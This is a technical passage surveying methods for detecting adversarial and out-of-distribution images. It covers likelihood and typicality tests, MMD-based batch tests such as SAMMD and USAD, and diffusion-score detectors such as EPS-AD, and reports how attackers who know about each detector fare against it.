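The corrections described so far treat the high likelihood of simple images as an error to remove. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) argues that a high likelihood can itself be a sign that an image is unusual. In that paper, a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generated anything that looked like a house number, even though it gave images of house numbers a higher likelihood than its training images.

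A biased coin shows how this is possible. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely single sequence of 3,072 tosses is all heads. In practice nobody would ever see it, because vastly more sequences have about 1,843 heads, and together those sequences have nearly all the probability.

The same thing happens with a bell curve in 3,072 dimensions. If every coordinate is independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the log-density is

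log p(x) = −‖x‖² / 2 + constant

The density of a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions is highest at the centre, where ‖x‖² is zero. For a random sample, ‖x‖² is the sum of 3,072 squares that each average 1, so it is close to 3,072. The log-density at the centre is higher than at a typical sample by half of that, or about 1,536 nats. (A nat is the unit of the natural logarithm, about 1.44 bits.) The log-densities of samples have a standard deviation of only about 39 nats, so the centre is about 39 standard deviations above their average.

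Nearly all samples lie in a thin shell about √3,072 ≈ 55.4 from the centre. The chance that a sample falls within half that distance is less than 10^−424. The density is much higher there, but not by enough to make up for the smaller volume, since halving a ball's radius leaves only 2^−3,072 of its volume.

Information theorists call the region where nearly all samples fall the typical set. They define it through the entropy H, which is the average negative log-likelihood of samples from the distribution. A batch of images belongs to the typical set if its average negative log-likelihood is close to H. The test flags the batch if

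| average of −log p(x) over the batch − H | > cutoff

Nalisnick and colleagues estimate H from the training images. They set the cutoff by repeatedly drawing batches from clean images held out of training and recording how far each batch's average is from H. For a single image, this is a two-sided test of likelihood. It differs slightly from the two-sided p-value, which ranks each end separately, because it applies one cutoff in both directions. If clean images have a long tail on the unlikely side, that tail sets the cutoff and makes the test less sensitive to images that are too likely.

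A single SVHN house number is hard to detect. Judging by the PixelCNN of Song and colleagues, the bits per dimension of clean CIFAR-10 images have a standard deviation of roughly 0.7. If the same is true of Glow, an average house number is about 1.5 standard deviations from the CIFAR-10 mean and has a two-sided p-value of about 0.12, far above α = 0.01. In the experiments, the typicality test flagged 42% of SVHN pairs and all batches of ten, and it falsely flagged about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches.

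### What a two-sided test still misses

An unusual image can have an ordinary likelihood. In the bell-curve example, the point whose first coordinate is 55.4 and whose other 3,071 coordinates are zero lies at the typical distance from the centre, so it gets the best possible result on the typicality test. But no random sample would look like this point, because its first coordinate is 55 standard deviations from the mean.

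Real datasets produced similar failures. Under a Glow trained on faces, CIFAR-10 images had almost the same likelihoods as the faces, and as a group they were even closer to the estimated entropy than the faces in the test set. No cutoff could have rejected the CIFAR-10 images without also rejecting the faces. With a PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST, the test flagged only about 1% of batches from NotMNIST, a dataset of letters in many fonts, even with 25 images per batch. With the other two models, it flagged every NotMNIST batch of that size.

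### Are the models to blame?

In *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, Just and Ghosal (2019) reject the idea that SVHN sits inside CIFAR-10 because that idea rests on the mean and variance of each pixel separately. The points in a ball placed in the hole of a ring have the same mean as the ring's points and a smaller variance in every direction, but the two shapes do not overlap. Just and Ghosal also showed that SVHN and CIFAR-10 are easy to tell apart. A neural network with only three hidden units, given a 30-number summary of each image, correctly classified 99.1% of the images from one dataset and 95.6% of those from the other.

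They then trained different density models on CIFAR-10. Masked autoregressive flows, which use ordinary dense layers where Glow uses convolutions, separated the two datasets with an AUC of 1.0. A single bell curve with a full covariance matrix, a much older and simpler model, did too. Unlike the simplified formula for the constant-volume flow, this bell curve accounts for how pixels vary together, so it can give an image a low density for an unusual combination of values even if each value is ordinary.

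The effect therefore isn't inevitable for this pair of datasets, and Just and Ghosal attribute it mainly to architecture and optimisation. Their results on FashionMNIST and MNIST are less encouraging. A small masked autoregressive flow reached an AUC of 0.918, but a larger one that fitted the FashionMNIST test images much better reached only 0.735. Another flexible flow was no better than chance until they transformed the data. A defender who picks the model with the best likelihood on clean images could therefore get a worse detector.

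The success of the plain Gaussian is also little evidence that a model recognises content. It stores only means and covariances, so it must separate house numbers from CIFAR-10 by low-level statistics. It is most sensitive in directions where clean images hardly vary. Carlini and Wagner evaded a similar detector, based on principal components, on MNIST by avoiding those directions.

In *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019) blame a different design choice, which is that flows usually map all images onto one bell curve even when the dataset consists of separate clusters, such as shoes and trousers. Stretching one connected region over several clusters leaves high density in the gaps between them. When they trained a Glow on FashionMNIST's trousers and sneakers with two bell curves instead of one, MNIST digits became less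 likely, and their average negative log-likelihood rose from 1,372 to 2,680. But the gaps cannot be the full explanation, because models trained on trousers alone or sneakers alone still gave the digits suspiciously high likelihoods. Kamoi and Kobayashi also used only small parts of each dataset, since a full one would need many clusters.

### A mismatch within SVHN

*The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* (Xiao, Zenn and Bamler, 2023) reports that the benchmark is flawed because SVHN's official training and test images do not come from the same distribution. The evidence is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much two sets of images differ in the features that a standard classifier extracts from them. The FID was 3.3 between two random subsets of the training images and 16.7 between a training subset and a test subset. For CIFAR-10, both comparisons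 gave 5.2.

A diffusion model and a variational autoencoder trained on SVHN both gave the test images a higher likelihood than the training images. The test images appear to be simpler. Mixing all the images and splitting them again at random removed the difference. The mismatch between the original sets hardly affected classifiers, which may be why nobody had noticed it.

Nalisnick and colleagues used the SVHN test images in 2018, which may partly explain the size of their gap. This choice is unlikely to explain the whole effect, which also appears with MNIST and with flat colours. The mismatch affects p-values on SVHN more directly, because clean images from the official test set are not exchangeable with images held out from the training set. A two-sided test calibrated on the held-out images could therefore raise too many false alarms on the test set.

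### Tables of data and brain recordings

High likelihoods for unfamiliar inputs seem to be mainly a problem with images. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) tested a simple flow on 47 tabular datasets, where each entry is a row of measurements. The flow had an average AUC of 0.86, higher than all 13 other detectors. The plain likelihood also did better than the typicality test.

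In this study, a case counts as counterintuitive only if most of the other detectors beat the likelihood by a clear margin. No dataset met this definition. A relative definition like this could hide failures that all methods share, but the flow's AUC fell below 0.5 on only one dataset, where most of the other detectors were also below 0.5. No detector beat the flow by more than 0.17 on any dataset.

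Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of dimensions and how strongly they are correlated. A dataset with much lower entropy than the training data can get a higher average likelihood even if it matches the model poorly. Under their assumptions, this advantage can be larger when the data has more dimensions. Most of the tabular datasets have fewer than 100 columns, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values.

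They checked this by reducing images to a smaller number of nearly independent components. With CIFAR-100 as the training data and SVHN as the unfamiliar data, the AUC was 0.08 with 1,024 components and 0.35 with 30, so using fewer components made the error less severe but did not remove it. When they swapped the two datasets, the likelihood worked as intended, but the same reduction lowered the AUC from 0.99 to 0.86.

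Brain recordings behave more like images. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (Bomatter and Gouk, 2026) compares several tests on electroencephalography (EEG) signals, which record electrical activity at the scalp. The researchers altered clean recordings in controlled ways and measured how well each test detected the change. A low-pass filter removes fast fluctuations, as blurring does to an image. The last column shows Signal in the Noise (SITN), an additional test by the same researchers.

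| Change to the recording | Likelihood | Typicality | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-pass filter, strong (15 Hz) | 0.016 | 0.975 | 0.990 |
| Low-pass filter, mild (45 Hz) | 0.461 | 0.507 | 0.822 |
| Wrong sampling rate (200 Hz) | 0.143 | 0.816 | 0.989 |
| High-pass filter (8 Hz) | 0.367 | 0.546 | 0.872 |
| All channels shuffled | 0.823 | 0.726 | 0.942 |

The strong low-pass filter reproduces the SVHN effect almost perfectly. Smoothed signals nearly always receive a higher likelihood than real ones, and a two-sided typicality test, which flags both unusually low and unusually high likelihoods, fixes the problem. That test hardly helps with the mild filter, which leaves the likelihood close to its usual value. Shuffling the channels lowers the likelihood, so a one-sided test for low likelihood does better than the two-sided test, which also flags high ones.

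SITN runs the generative model backwards to turn the recording into noise, then checks whether this noise looks like random draws from a bell curve. This can catch inputs that the typicality test misses, such as the point with one coordinate at 55.4 and zeros everywhere else. The benchmark did not include any changes made by an attacker, so it did not measure how hard SITN is to evade.

Bomatter and Gouk also looked at which recordings a medical classifier got wrong. On unaltered recordings, SITN's output was a poor predictor of these errors, except for the most extreme 1%. The classifier's own confidence predicted them much better.

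### What this means for adversarial images

A one-sided test that flags only low likelihoods cannot flag an input for being too likely, however strange it is. It can also miss an attack that lowers the likelihood of a smooth image, because smooth images start with a high likelihood and their log-likelihood can fall by many bits before the test flags them.

A clean CIFAR-10 image that is as smooth as an average house number takes 2.39 bits per dimension. In the rough model from the earlier sections, the density model predicts each value of such an image with a standard deviation of about 1.3 levels, and changing every value by δ levels in an unpredictable pattern adds about 0.45 × δ² bits per dimension. An attacker can therefore change every value by about 1.5 levels before the image becomes as unlikely as an average CIFAR-10 photograph, which has a one-sided p-value of around 0.5. Carlini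 and Wagner's attack needed less than one level per value on a similar dataset and classifier, so an attacker who starts with smooth images may not need to know anything about the detector.

A two-sided test does not solve this, since the altered image has an ordinary likelihood. Correcting for complexity looks more promising, because it compares a smooth image with what is expected of smooth images, but it can also remove the signal that made the attack detectable. A compressor needs extra bits to store an adversarial pattern, and if the pattern adds as many bits to the compressed size as to the density model's negative log-likelihood, S stays the same.

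## Testing batches of images against clean data

A change that is too small to detect in one image may be detectable in a batch of a hundred images that share it. In the rough model from the earlier sections, changing every pixel value by one level adds about 0.18 bits per dimension, while the scores of clean CIFAR-10 images have a standard deviation of about 0.7. A likelihood test that flags 5% of clean images would therefore flag only about 8% of altered ones. The average score of 100 images has a standard deviation of about 0.07, so a test on that average that flags 5% of clean batches would flag about 82% of batches in which every image is altered.

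The typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues pools images in this way but uses only their likelihoods. A two-sample test is more general and needs no density model. The defender keeps a reference set of clean images, collects a batch of incoming images (the queries), and tests whether both sets could come from the same distribution.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

The usual test statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a kernel, a function k that measures how similar two images are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

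k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / b²)

It equals 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth b. If x and x′ are independent clean images, and y and y′ are independent queries, then

MMD² = average of k(x, x′) + average of k(y, y′) − 2 × average of k(x, y)

When both sets come from the same distribution, images are as similar across the sets as within them, so MMD² is zero. With a Gaussian kernel, it is zero only when the distributions are the same. The defender estimates the three averages from all pairs of different images. The inputs to the kernel can be raw pixels, a classifier's features, or statistics from a diffusion model.

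Suppose each image is a single number, the clean set is 1, 2, 3, 4, the queries are 6, 7, 8, 9, and b² is 8. The average similarity is 0.70 within each set and 0.12 between them, so MMD² is 0.70 + 0.70 − 2 × 0.12, or about 1.16.

### The permutation test

To find out whether 1.16 is unusually large, the defender pools the two sets, deals the images at random into two new sets of the original sizes, and computes MMD² again. After R such shuffles,

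p-value = (1 + number of shuffles with an MMD² at least as large as the original) / (R + 1)

The batch test ranks ways of splitting the data, just as the single-image test ranks images. If the queries are clean, all the images are exchangeable, so the original split is no more likely than any other to have one of the largest values. The test therefore flags a clean batch with probability at most α.

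There are 70 ways to split the eight numbers in the example into two sets of four. Only the original split and the same split with the two sets swapped reach 1.16. Trying all 70 gives a p-value of 2/70, or about 0.029, so a test with α = 0.05 flags the batch. With real images there are too many splits to try them all, so the defender uses a random sample.

### Early success and a failed re-test

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) proposed this test for adversarial examples in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*. They argued that adversarial examples must have a different distribution from the training data, because otherwise the classifier would label them correctly. This argument holds for a batch of only misclassified images, but it guarantees only a difference in the classifier's error rate, which the defender can't measure without the correct labels. It doesn't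 establish whether a kernel can distinguish the images from clean ones or how many images the test would need.

They measured both on MNIST, using a Gaussian kernel on raw pixels. The last column gives the batch size at which all 200 repetitions of the test detected the attack at α = 0.05:

| Change to the digits | MMD from clean digits | Images needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.105 | |
| Attack on a decision tree, about 1 pixel | 0.100 | More than 500 |
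| JSMA, about 20 pixels | 0.140 | 100 |
| FGSM, about 70 levels | 0.603 | 50 |
| Mirror image | 0.306 | |
| Blur | 1.021 | |

The JSMA attack changes a few selected pixels by a lot. As with the PixelCNN detector, attacks that change the image more are easier to detect. The harmless changes in the last two rows also produce large discrepancies, and blur moves the digits further from the clean ones than FGSM does.

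Carlini and Wagner repeated the test with their own attack, without trying to evade the test. It missed the attack on MNIST with batches of 100 images, and on CIFAR-10 even with the whole test set of 10,000 images. They concluded that statistical tests would not detect adversarial examples without significant modification. Grosse and colleagues acknowledged the weakness in a footnote, noting that such attacks take more computation.

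Even 10,000 images were not enough, probably because a kernel that compares raw pixels gives almost the same similarities before and after Carlini and Wagner's attack. With pixel values from 0 to 1, two random CIFAR-10 images are about 20 apart in L2 distance. The attack moves an image by an average of about 0.17, less than 1% of that.

### A kernel built on the classifier's features

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, ran the Gaussian-kernel test against six attacks on CIFAR-10 and confirmed that it fails to detect them. They attributed the failure to how earlier researchers had used MMD. The kernel compared raw pixels, nobody had tuned its bandwidth, and the permutation test assumed that adversarial images are independent of one another.

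Their own version, semantic-aware MMD (SAMMD), also compares the features that the classifier computes in its second-to-last layer:

k(x, y) = [(1 − w) · s(x, y) + w] · q(x, y)

Here s is a Gaussian kernel on the features, q is a Gaussian kernel on the pixels, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. An attack has to change the features to change the label, so a pixel change that barely affects q can change s a lot. SAMMD uses part of the reference set and part of the queries to choose w and the two bandwidths, aiming for the highest detection rate, then runs the test on the rest.

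The objection about independence concerns cases such as an attacker making four adversarial images from one photograph. Gao and colleagues showed that such images can make an ordinary MMD test reject too often when it compares sets from the same source. They replaced the shuffles with a "wild bootstrap", which multiplies the terms of the statistic by correlated random numbers. However, a false alarm can only happen on a clean batch, so dependence among adversarial images doesn't affect the defender's false-positive rate. Dependence among clean queries does affect it, because a permutation test may flag 50 consecutive frames from one camera simply because they are not exchangeable with 50 unrelated photographs.

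With sets of 500 images and ε = 8, SAMMD had the highest detection rate of the valid tests against each of the six attacks. Two other feature-based tests, which Gao and colleagues adapted from single-image detectors, flagged far more than 5% of clean batches. SAMMD also worked when the attacker targeted a different classifier from the one that supplied the features, although both were ResNets of similar design.

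They also tested an attacker who knows about the test, using PGD to fool the classifier and reduce the test statistic at the same time. They argue that such an attacker can only target a version of the test with fixed settings, because the defender retunes the kernel on every batch. Only 61% of the resulting images fooled the classifier, compared with 100% for the ordinary attack, and the test still detected them.

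One of their results casts doubt on the strength of this attack. When they used PGD only to reduce the test statistic, 89% of the images still fooled the classifier. Clean images already have a discrepancy close to zero, so an attack with that single goal should produce nearly clean images that the classifier mostly gets right. The optimiser probably did not find good solutions, and a better attack might have evaded the test.

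### What MMD misses in small batches

SAMMD, an MMD test on the classifier's features, needs many images to work well. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) found in *USAD* that it detected 91% of batches made up entirely of adversarial images with 100 images per batch, 78% with 50 and 59% with 20.

They attribute this to what MMD measures. A kernel in effect maps each image to a point in a very high-dimensional space, and MMD is the distance between the average points of the two sets. In their experiments, the features of adversarial images were much more spread out than those of clean images, but the MMD values of clean and adversarial batches overlapped heavily. MMD would also reveal a difference in spread with a large enough sample, but it often doesn't with a small one.

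In the example with single numbers, queries of −2, 1, 4 and 7 have the same average as the clean set 1, 2, 3, 4 but are much more spread out. Yet their MMD² is only 0.03, compared with 1.16 for the shifted queries.

### The two statistics in USAD

USAD stands for Uncertainty-aware Statistical Adversarial Detection. Its first statistic, the variance discrepancy (VD), compares spread directly. With a Gaussian kernel on the classifier's features, the spread of a set Z is

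V(Z) = 1 − average similarity between different images in Z

and the statistic is

VD = (V(clean) − V(queries))²

VD is about 0.28 for the queries −2, 1, 4 and 7. It is exactly zero for 6, 7, 8 and 9, because shifting a set does not change its spread. VD therefore misses shifts, which are the differences that MMD detects best. Because VD squares the difference in spread, it also detects queries that are unusually close together.

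The second statistic, the perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD), is based on how stable each image's features are under noise. Zhou and colleagues make 200 copies of an image, add faint random noise with a standard deviation of one level to each, and compute the classifier's features for every copy. The covariance matrix of these features shows how much they vary and in which directions. Attacks often stop just beyond the border between two classes, where the researchers expect noise to disturb the features more. PCD is the MMD² between the covariance matrices of the clean images and those of the queries.

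USAD combines the two values in a vector T = (VD, PCD):

USAD = T · Σ⁻¹ · Tᵀ

Σ is the covariance matrix of VD and PCD, estimated from many pairs of clean sets. If the two statistics were uncorrelated, USAD would divide each by its standard deviation on clean data, square the results, and add them. The full formula also avoids counting the same evidence twice when the statistics rise and fall together. A permutation test with 100 shuffles then decides whether to flag the batch. The test's limit on false alarms holds if the images used to estimate Σ are separate from those being tested.

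The table shows detection rates, in per cent, for PGD at ε = 4 on CIFAR-10, with α = 0.05. MMD-DUAL, which combines several kernels, was the strongest competing method.

| Images per batch | SAMMD | MMD-DUAL | PCD | VD | USAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29 | 75 | 49 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 49 | 98 | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 | 83 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

VD alone accounts for USAD's success here, but PCD matters more where VD is weak. For FGSM at ε = 4 on ImageNet, with 50 images per batch, VD detected 52% of the batches, PCD 93% and USAD 97%. SAMMD may be at a disadvantage because it uses part of each small batch for tuning. Its detection rate also depended more on which classifier the attacker had targeted. For AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, SAMMD's rate with 50 images per batch fell from 99.5% to 39% when the images came from an attack on a different network,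 while USAD still detected every batch.

Smaller changes were harder to detect. At ε = 1 with 50 images, USAD's detection rate on CIFAR-10 ranged from 22% for BIM to 81% for FGSM. Changes this small matter because Carlini and Wagner's attack on a similar classifier needed to alter values by less than one level on average. In a separate experiment with PGD at ε = 1, adding MMD to USAD as a third statistic lowered the detection rate from 77% to 61%.

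### Batches that are mostly clean

Real batches will usually contain both clean and adversarial images. Zhou and colleagues replaced part of each 50-image batch with clean images, again using PGD at ε = 4. The table shows how often each test flagged the batch, in per cent:

| Clean share of the batch | SAMMD | VD | USAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| 40% | 34 | 100 | 100 |
| 60% | 20 | 100 | 90 |
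| 80% | 5 | 78 | 35 |
| 100% | 4 | 6 | 4 |

When ten of the 50 images were adversarial, VD alone did more than twice as well as the combined test. PCD had almost no signal left at that proportion, and including it mostly added noise.

Larger batches help only up to a point. With attacks at ε = 8 making up 10% of the queries, USAD's detection rate rose from 65% with 50 images to 96% with 1,000. At 5% it rose from 15% to 40%, and at 1% it stayed close to the false-positive rate. Zhou and colleagues explain this with a scaling rule in which halving the share of adversarial images requires about four times as large an effective sample:

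effective sample size = n × m / (n + m)

where n is the number of reference images and m the number of queries. With 100 reference images, the effective sample can never exceed 100, however many queries arrive.

Under this rule, rare attacks are practically impossible to detect with a batch test. A batch of 1,000 images, 10% of them adversarial, has an effective sample size of about 91. If only 1 input in 10,000 is adversarial, the share is a thousand times smaller, and a comparable detection rate would require an effective sample size about a million times larger, or roughly 90 million. A batch test is more useful against an attacker who submits many adversarial images in a short time.

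### Attackers who know about the batch test

Zhou and colleagues tested USAD against a version of PGD designed to both increase the classifier's error and reduce the test statistic. At ε = 4 with ten images per batch, VD's detection rate fell from 100% to 19% and PCD's from 49% to 39%. USAD still detected 82% of the batches, and it detected all of them when each batch had 30 or more images.

VD is easy to evade because it summarises the batch in one number, and the attacker only has to keep the average similarity at its usual value. PCD seems harder to evade because the attacker has to find images whose features respond to noise as those of clean images do. PCD therefore seems to be the main reason USAD remains effective here.

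The PGD attack took only five steps, so USAD's perfect detection rate against it is a poor guide to how well larger batches withstand aware attackers. An appendix reports a stronger test, in which an aware version of the Carlini-Wagner attack optimised each image for 200 steps. With 50 images per batch, USAD detected only 45% of the batches. PFD, a recent single-image detector, detected none of the images under an equivalent attack. The test fixed the weight on evading the detector at 1, but an attacker could try other values.

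An attacker who knows about the test may be able to evade it without optimising against it, by mixing adversarial images with ordinary ones. At ε = 8, USAD flagged just 5% of batches with one adversarial image for every 50 ordinary ones, the same as its nominal false-positive rate. Sending so many ordinary images slows the attacker down, which may help the defender, but any single adversarial image can still get through.

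### Finding the adversarial images in a batch

A flagged batch doesn't tell the defender which images are adversarial. Grosse and colleagues considered this the main limitation of their test. If the defender rejects a flagged batch of 50 that contains ten adversarial images, 40 clean ones are rejected too. The single-image likelihood test gives each image its own p-value, and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can use these to pick out the suspicious images in a batch. But that only works if individual adversarial images rank very low in likelihood among clean ones, whereas a batch test can add up differences too small to detect in any one image.

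USAD offers a partial remedy. VD and PCD are sums with one term for each query, so the defender can rank the queries by their contributions and inspect the largest first. Zhou and colleagues give no guarantee for this ranking, and suggest using the batch test as a monitor. After an alarm, the defender could slow traffic from one source, run a detector that needs more compute, or ask a person to look. The defender also has to wait for a batch to fill, and some of the images may have caused harm by then.

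### Harmless changes

Like the single-image test, a batch test can flag any change in the source of the images, including a harmless one. Zhou and colleagues checked for this using CIFAR-10.1, a set of clean photographs from outside the original CIFAR-10 dataset. With the tests set to a 5% false-positive rate, PCD flagged 7.8% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches and VD flagged 9.8%.

Attacks at ε = 4 changed both statistics far more. When the researchers raised the cutoffs so that only 1% of CIFAR-10.1 batches triggered an alarm, VD and PCD each still detected more than 99% of the PGD batches. Raising the cutoffs works if the defender has examples of the harmless change in advance and the attack produces a larger difference than that change. Weak or diluted attacks may not produce a large enough difference.

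Pooling images also makes harmless differences easier to detect. Suppose a new camera raises the negative log-likelihood of every image by 0.07 bits per dimension, a tenth of the standard deviation among clean images. A single-image likelihood test with α = 0.05 would flag about 6% of the new photographs. Averaging over 100 images would flag about 26% of batches, and averaging over 1,000 would flag about 94%.

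## Scores from diffusion models

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step. It learns to do this by estimating the score, the gradient of the log-density with respect to the image. Since 2021, researchers have built detectors that use the score instead of the log-likelihood.

Detectors use the score instead of the density partly for practical reasons. Diffusion models produce better images than most earlier generative models, but they learn the score (the gradient of the log density) rather than the density. The survey *Anomaly Detection and Generation with Diffusion Models* (2025) warns that recovering the density from the score can take a lot of computation and is prone to error in high dimensions. The score is also easier to learn. A density has to add up to one over all possible images, so its formula contains a constant that can't feasibly be computed for a flexible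 model. That constant is the same for every image, so it disappears from the gradient.

The score also contains more information than the log-likelihood, which is a single number. The score of a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 entries, one for each pixel value. Each entry is the rate at which the log-density changes as that value increases.

### Distance from the data

For a bell curve in one dimension, with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

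log p(x) = −(x − μ)² / (2σ²) + constant

score(x) = −(x − μ) / σ²

If a pixel value has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 2, the score is −0.5 at 102 and −2 at 108. The score points back towards the mean, and its size grows in proportion to the distance. A large score norm, which is the length of the score vector, therefore suggests an image away from the data.

The norm and the likelihood rank images differently when some directions vary more than others. For independent coordinates with standard deviations σᵢ,

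−2 log p(x) = Σ (xᵢ − μᵢ)² / σᵢ² + constant

‖score(x)‖² = Σ (xᵢ − μᵢ)² / σᵢ⁴

Suppose the overall brightness of an image has a standard deviation of 20 and some fine detail has a standard deviation of 2. If each is one standard deviation from its mean, each adds 1 to the first sum. In the second sum, the brightness adds 0.0025 and the fine detail adds 0.25, a hundred times as much. The score norm therefore depends mostly on faint patterns in directions where clean images hardly vary, rather than on large, ordinary differences between photographs. Many attacks leave traces in those directions.

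An improbable image can also have a small score, because the gradient is zero at the minima of the density as well as at its peaks. If the data form two equal bell curves centred at 0 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 1, the score at 5 is exactly zero, even though the density there is about 1/130,000 of the density at the peaks.

Diffusion models learn the score from noisy images. During training, developers add random noise with standard deviation τ to a clean image, and the network learns to recover the original. If x̃ is the noisy image and x̂ the network's best estimate of the original, then

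score(x̃) = (x̂ − x̃) / τ²

The score norm thus measures how much the network would change an image to clean it. Developers repeat the training at many noise levels, and the score depends on the level. In the pixel example, noise with standard deviation τ widens the bell curve, and the score becomes −(x − μ)/(σ² + τ²). With τ = 4, the score at 108 shrinks from −2 to −0.4.

### Detection by the score norm

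*Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models* (Yoon, Hwang and Lee, 2021) used the score norm to decide how strongly to purify an image. Like PixelDefend, the method is meant to repair images before they are classified. It adds random noise to mask any adversarial pattern, then follows the score towards more probable images. The noise has a standard deviation of about 64 levels and also damages clean images. On CIFAR-10, purification lowered clean accuracy from 95.8% to 86.1%.

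They therefore computed the score norm first and added only a fifth as much noise to images with a norm below 25. Clean accuracy rose to 95.7%, while accuracy under an attack that took the purifier into account stayed at about 70%. This worked because attacked images usually had larger norms than clean ones, as histograms of the norms showed.

The exception was a pair of "joint attacks", which target the classifier and the score model together. The simpler one repeats the step

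x′ = x + 2 · [½ sign(score(x)) + ½ sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))]

where L is the classifier's loss and pixel values run from 0 to 255. A value moves by two levels if the same change raises both the density and the loss, and otherwise it stays where it is. Yoon and colleagues included this attack because an image with a small norm would escape purification. They published histograms and no detection rates, so the size of the effect is unclear, but the first paper to detect attacks with the score norm also contained an attack that evades it. The attack follows the same recipe that Uesato and colleagues had used against the PixelCNN detector.

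Their tests on accidentally damaged images hint that the score norm, like the likelihood, tends to miss smooth images. For blurred images, choosing the purification strength by the norm reduced accuracy from 75.5% to 71.8%, close to the 72.7% that the classifier achieved with no purification. Blurred images probably have small norms and so received little noise. For images with added noise, accuracy was almost unchanged (84.7% before, 84.6% after), presumably because nearly all of these images had large norms.

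### Averaging over noise levels

A detector based on a single score depends heavily on the noise level at which the defender computes the score, and the defender can't know the best level without knowing the attack. In diffusion models, these levels usually run from 1 to 1,000. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score*, used the score norm to detect a version of FGSM on ImageNet, with an AUC of 0.48 at level 1, 0.88 at level 20 and 0.60 at level 100.

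Their solution is to average the score over many levels. They call the result the expected perturbation score (EPS):

S(x) = average of ∇ₓ log p_t(x) over noise levels t up to T

Here p_t is the density of clean images after adding noise of level t. To compute S(x), the defender makes a noisy copy of the image at every level up to T, uses a ready-made diffusion model to estimate the score of each copy, and averages the resulting vectors. Zhang and colleagues set T to 20 for CIFAR-10 and 50 for ImageNet. With the usual noise schedule, the noise in the noisiest copies has a standard deviation of about 10 for CIFAR-10 and 22 for ImageNet, on the 0–255 pixel scale.

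The average is a vector as large as the image. Reducing it to its norm would discard its direction, so their detector, EPS-AD, compares the whole vector with those of clean images. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) from the batch tests, with a "batch" of one image. For a Gaussian kernel k, this simplifies to

MMD² = constant − 2 × average of k(S(xᵢ), S(x)) over the clean images xᵢ

The detector flags an image if its average score is too unlike those of clean images.

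EPS-AD is trained partly on attacked images, so it is not a pure density test. Before applying the Gaussian kernel, it passes the average scores through a neural network that Zhang and colleagues trained on 10,000 clean images and 20,000 images attacked with two versions of FGSM at ε = 1. The network learned from these examples which differences matter, whereas the PixelCNN detector was trained without attacked images.

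### What EPS-AD detects

Zhang and colleagues tested twelve attacks, ten of which the detector had not been trained on. At ε = 4, the AUC was at least 0.999 for every attack on CIFAR-10 and 1.000 for every attack on ImageNet. The table compares EPS-AD with two simpler detectors on ImageNet, where the differences are largest:

| Attack | Norm of one score | Norm of the average score | EPS-AD |
|---|---|---|---|
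| FGSM, ε = 4 | 0.983 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| PGD, ε = 4 | 0.897 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| BIM, ε = 4 | 0.721 | 0.922 | 1.000 |
| FGSM, ε = 1 | 0.565 | 0.694 | 0.998 |
| PGD, ε = 1 | 0.535 | 0.615 | 0.964 |
| CW, ε = 1 | 0.535 | 0.617 | 0.955 |

At ε = 1, both norms are little better than guessing, and most of the success comes from the trained comparison. The average scores matter too. When the researchers gave the same comparison raw images instead, its AUC at ε = 4 was only about 0.71.

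The CW result needs some caution because this version of the attack takes five steps within a fixed budget and may leave larger traces than the original.

Zhang and colleagues support the method with a theorem for the case where clean images follow a simple bell curve. In that case, the average scores of clean images are centred on zero, and an attack that adds ε to an image shifts its average score by an amount proportional to ε. The shift gets smaller as the noise increases, which would favour using as little noise as possible. But in experiments on CIFAR-10, the AUC against a version of FGSM rose from 0.52 with a single noise level to 0.999 with 20, and fell only slowly after that. The theorem does not explain why the detector needs so many levels.

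The researchers also replaced the diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on ImageNet and again tested CIFAR-10 images. At ε = 2 the AUC stayed between 0.966 and 0.999, about as high as with the original model. This suggests that the detector relies on properties that photographs in general share, such as the texture of their fine detail, much as PixelCNN and Glow did.

Each test used 500 clean and 500 attacked images, which is too few to measure a very low false-positive rate. A detector that flagged none of the 500 clean images could still have a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. If 1 input in 10,000 were an attack, a 0.6% rate would produce about 60 false alarms for every attack. Zhou and colleagues point out that EPS-AD does not explicitly control false alarms. A defender could add this control by ranking the detector's output against a separate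 calibration set.

Other researchers have confirmed that EPS-AD does well when the attacker doesn't take it into account. *Detecting Adversarial Data using Perturbation Forgery* (2024) tested it on a 100-class version of ImageNet, with 1,000 attacked images per attack. The paper's own detector, PFD, also did well, with an AUC above 0.99 on two of the attacks. But PFD caught none of the images in Zhou and colleagues' aware attack, so a high AUC on attacks that don't account for a detector is weak evidence of how it will do against attackers who know about it.

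### An attacker who knows about EPS-AD

Zhang and colleagues did test an aware attacker on CIFAR-10. They used PGD at ε = 4 to maximise

classifier's loss − α · MMD²

With α = 0, the attack fooled the classifier 96% of the time, and the detector's AUC was 1.000. With α = 1, it succeeded only 4% of the time, and the AUC was still 0.915. The paper concludes that the detector is robust, because bringing an image closer to the clean ones makes it less likely to fool the classifier.

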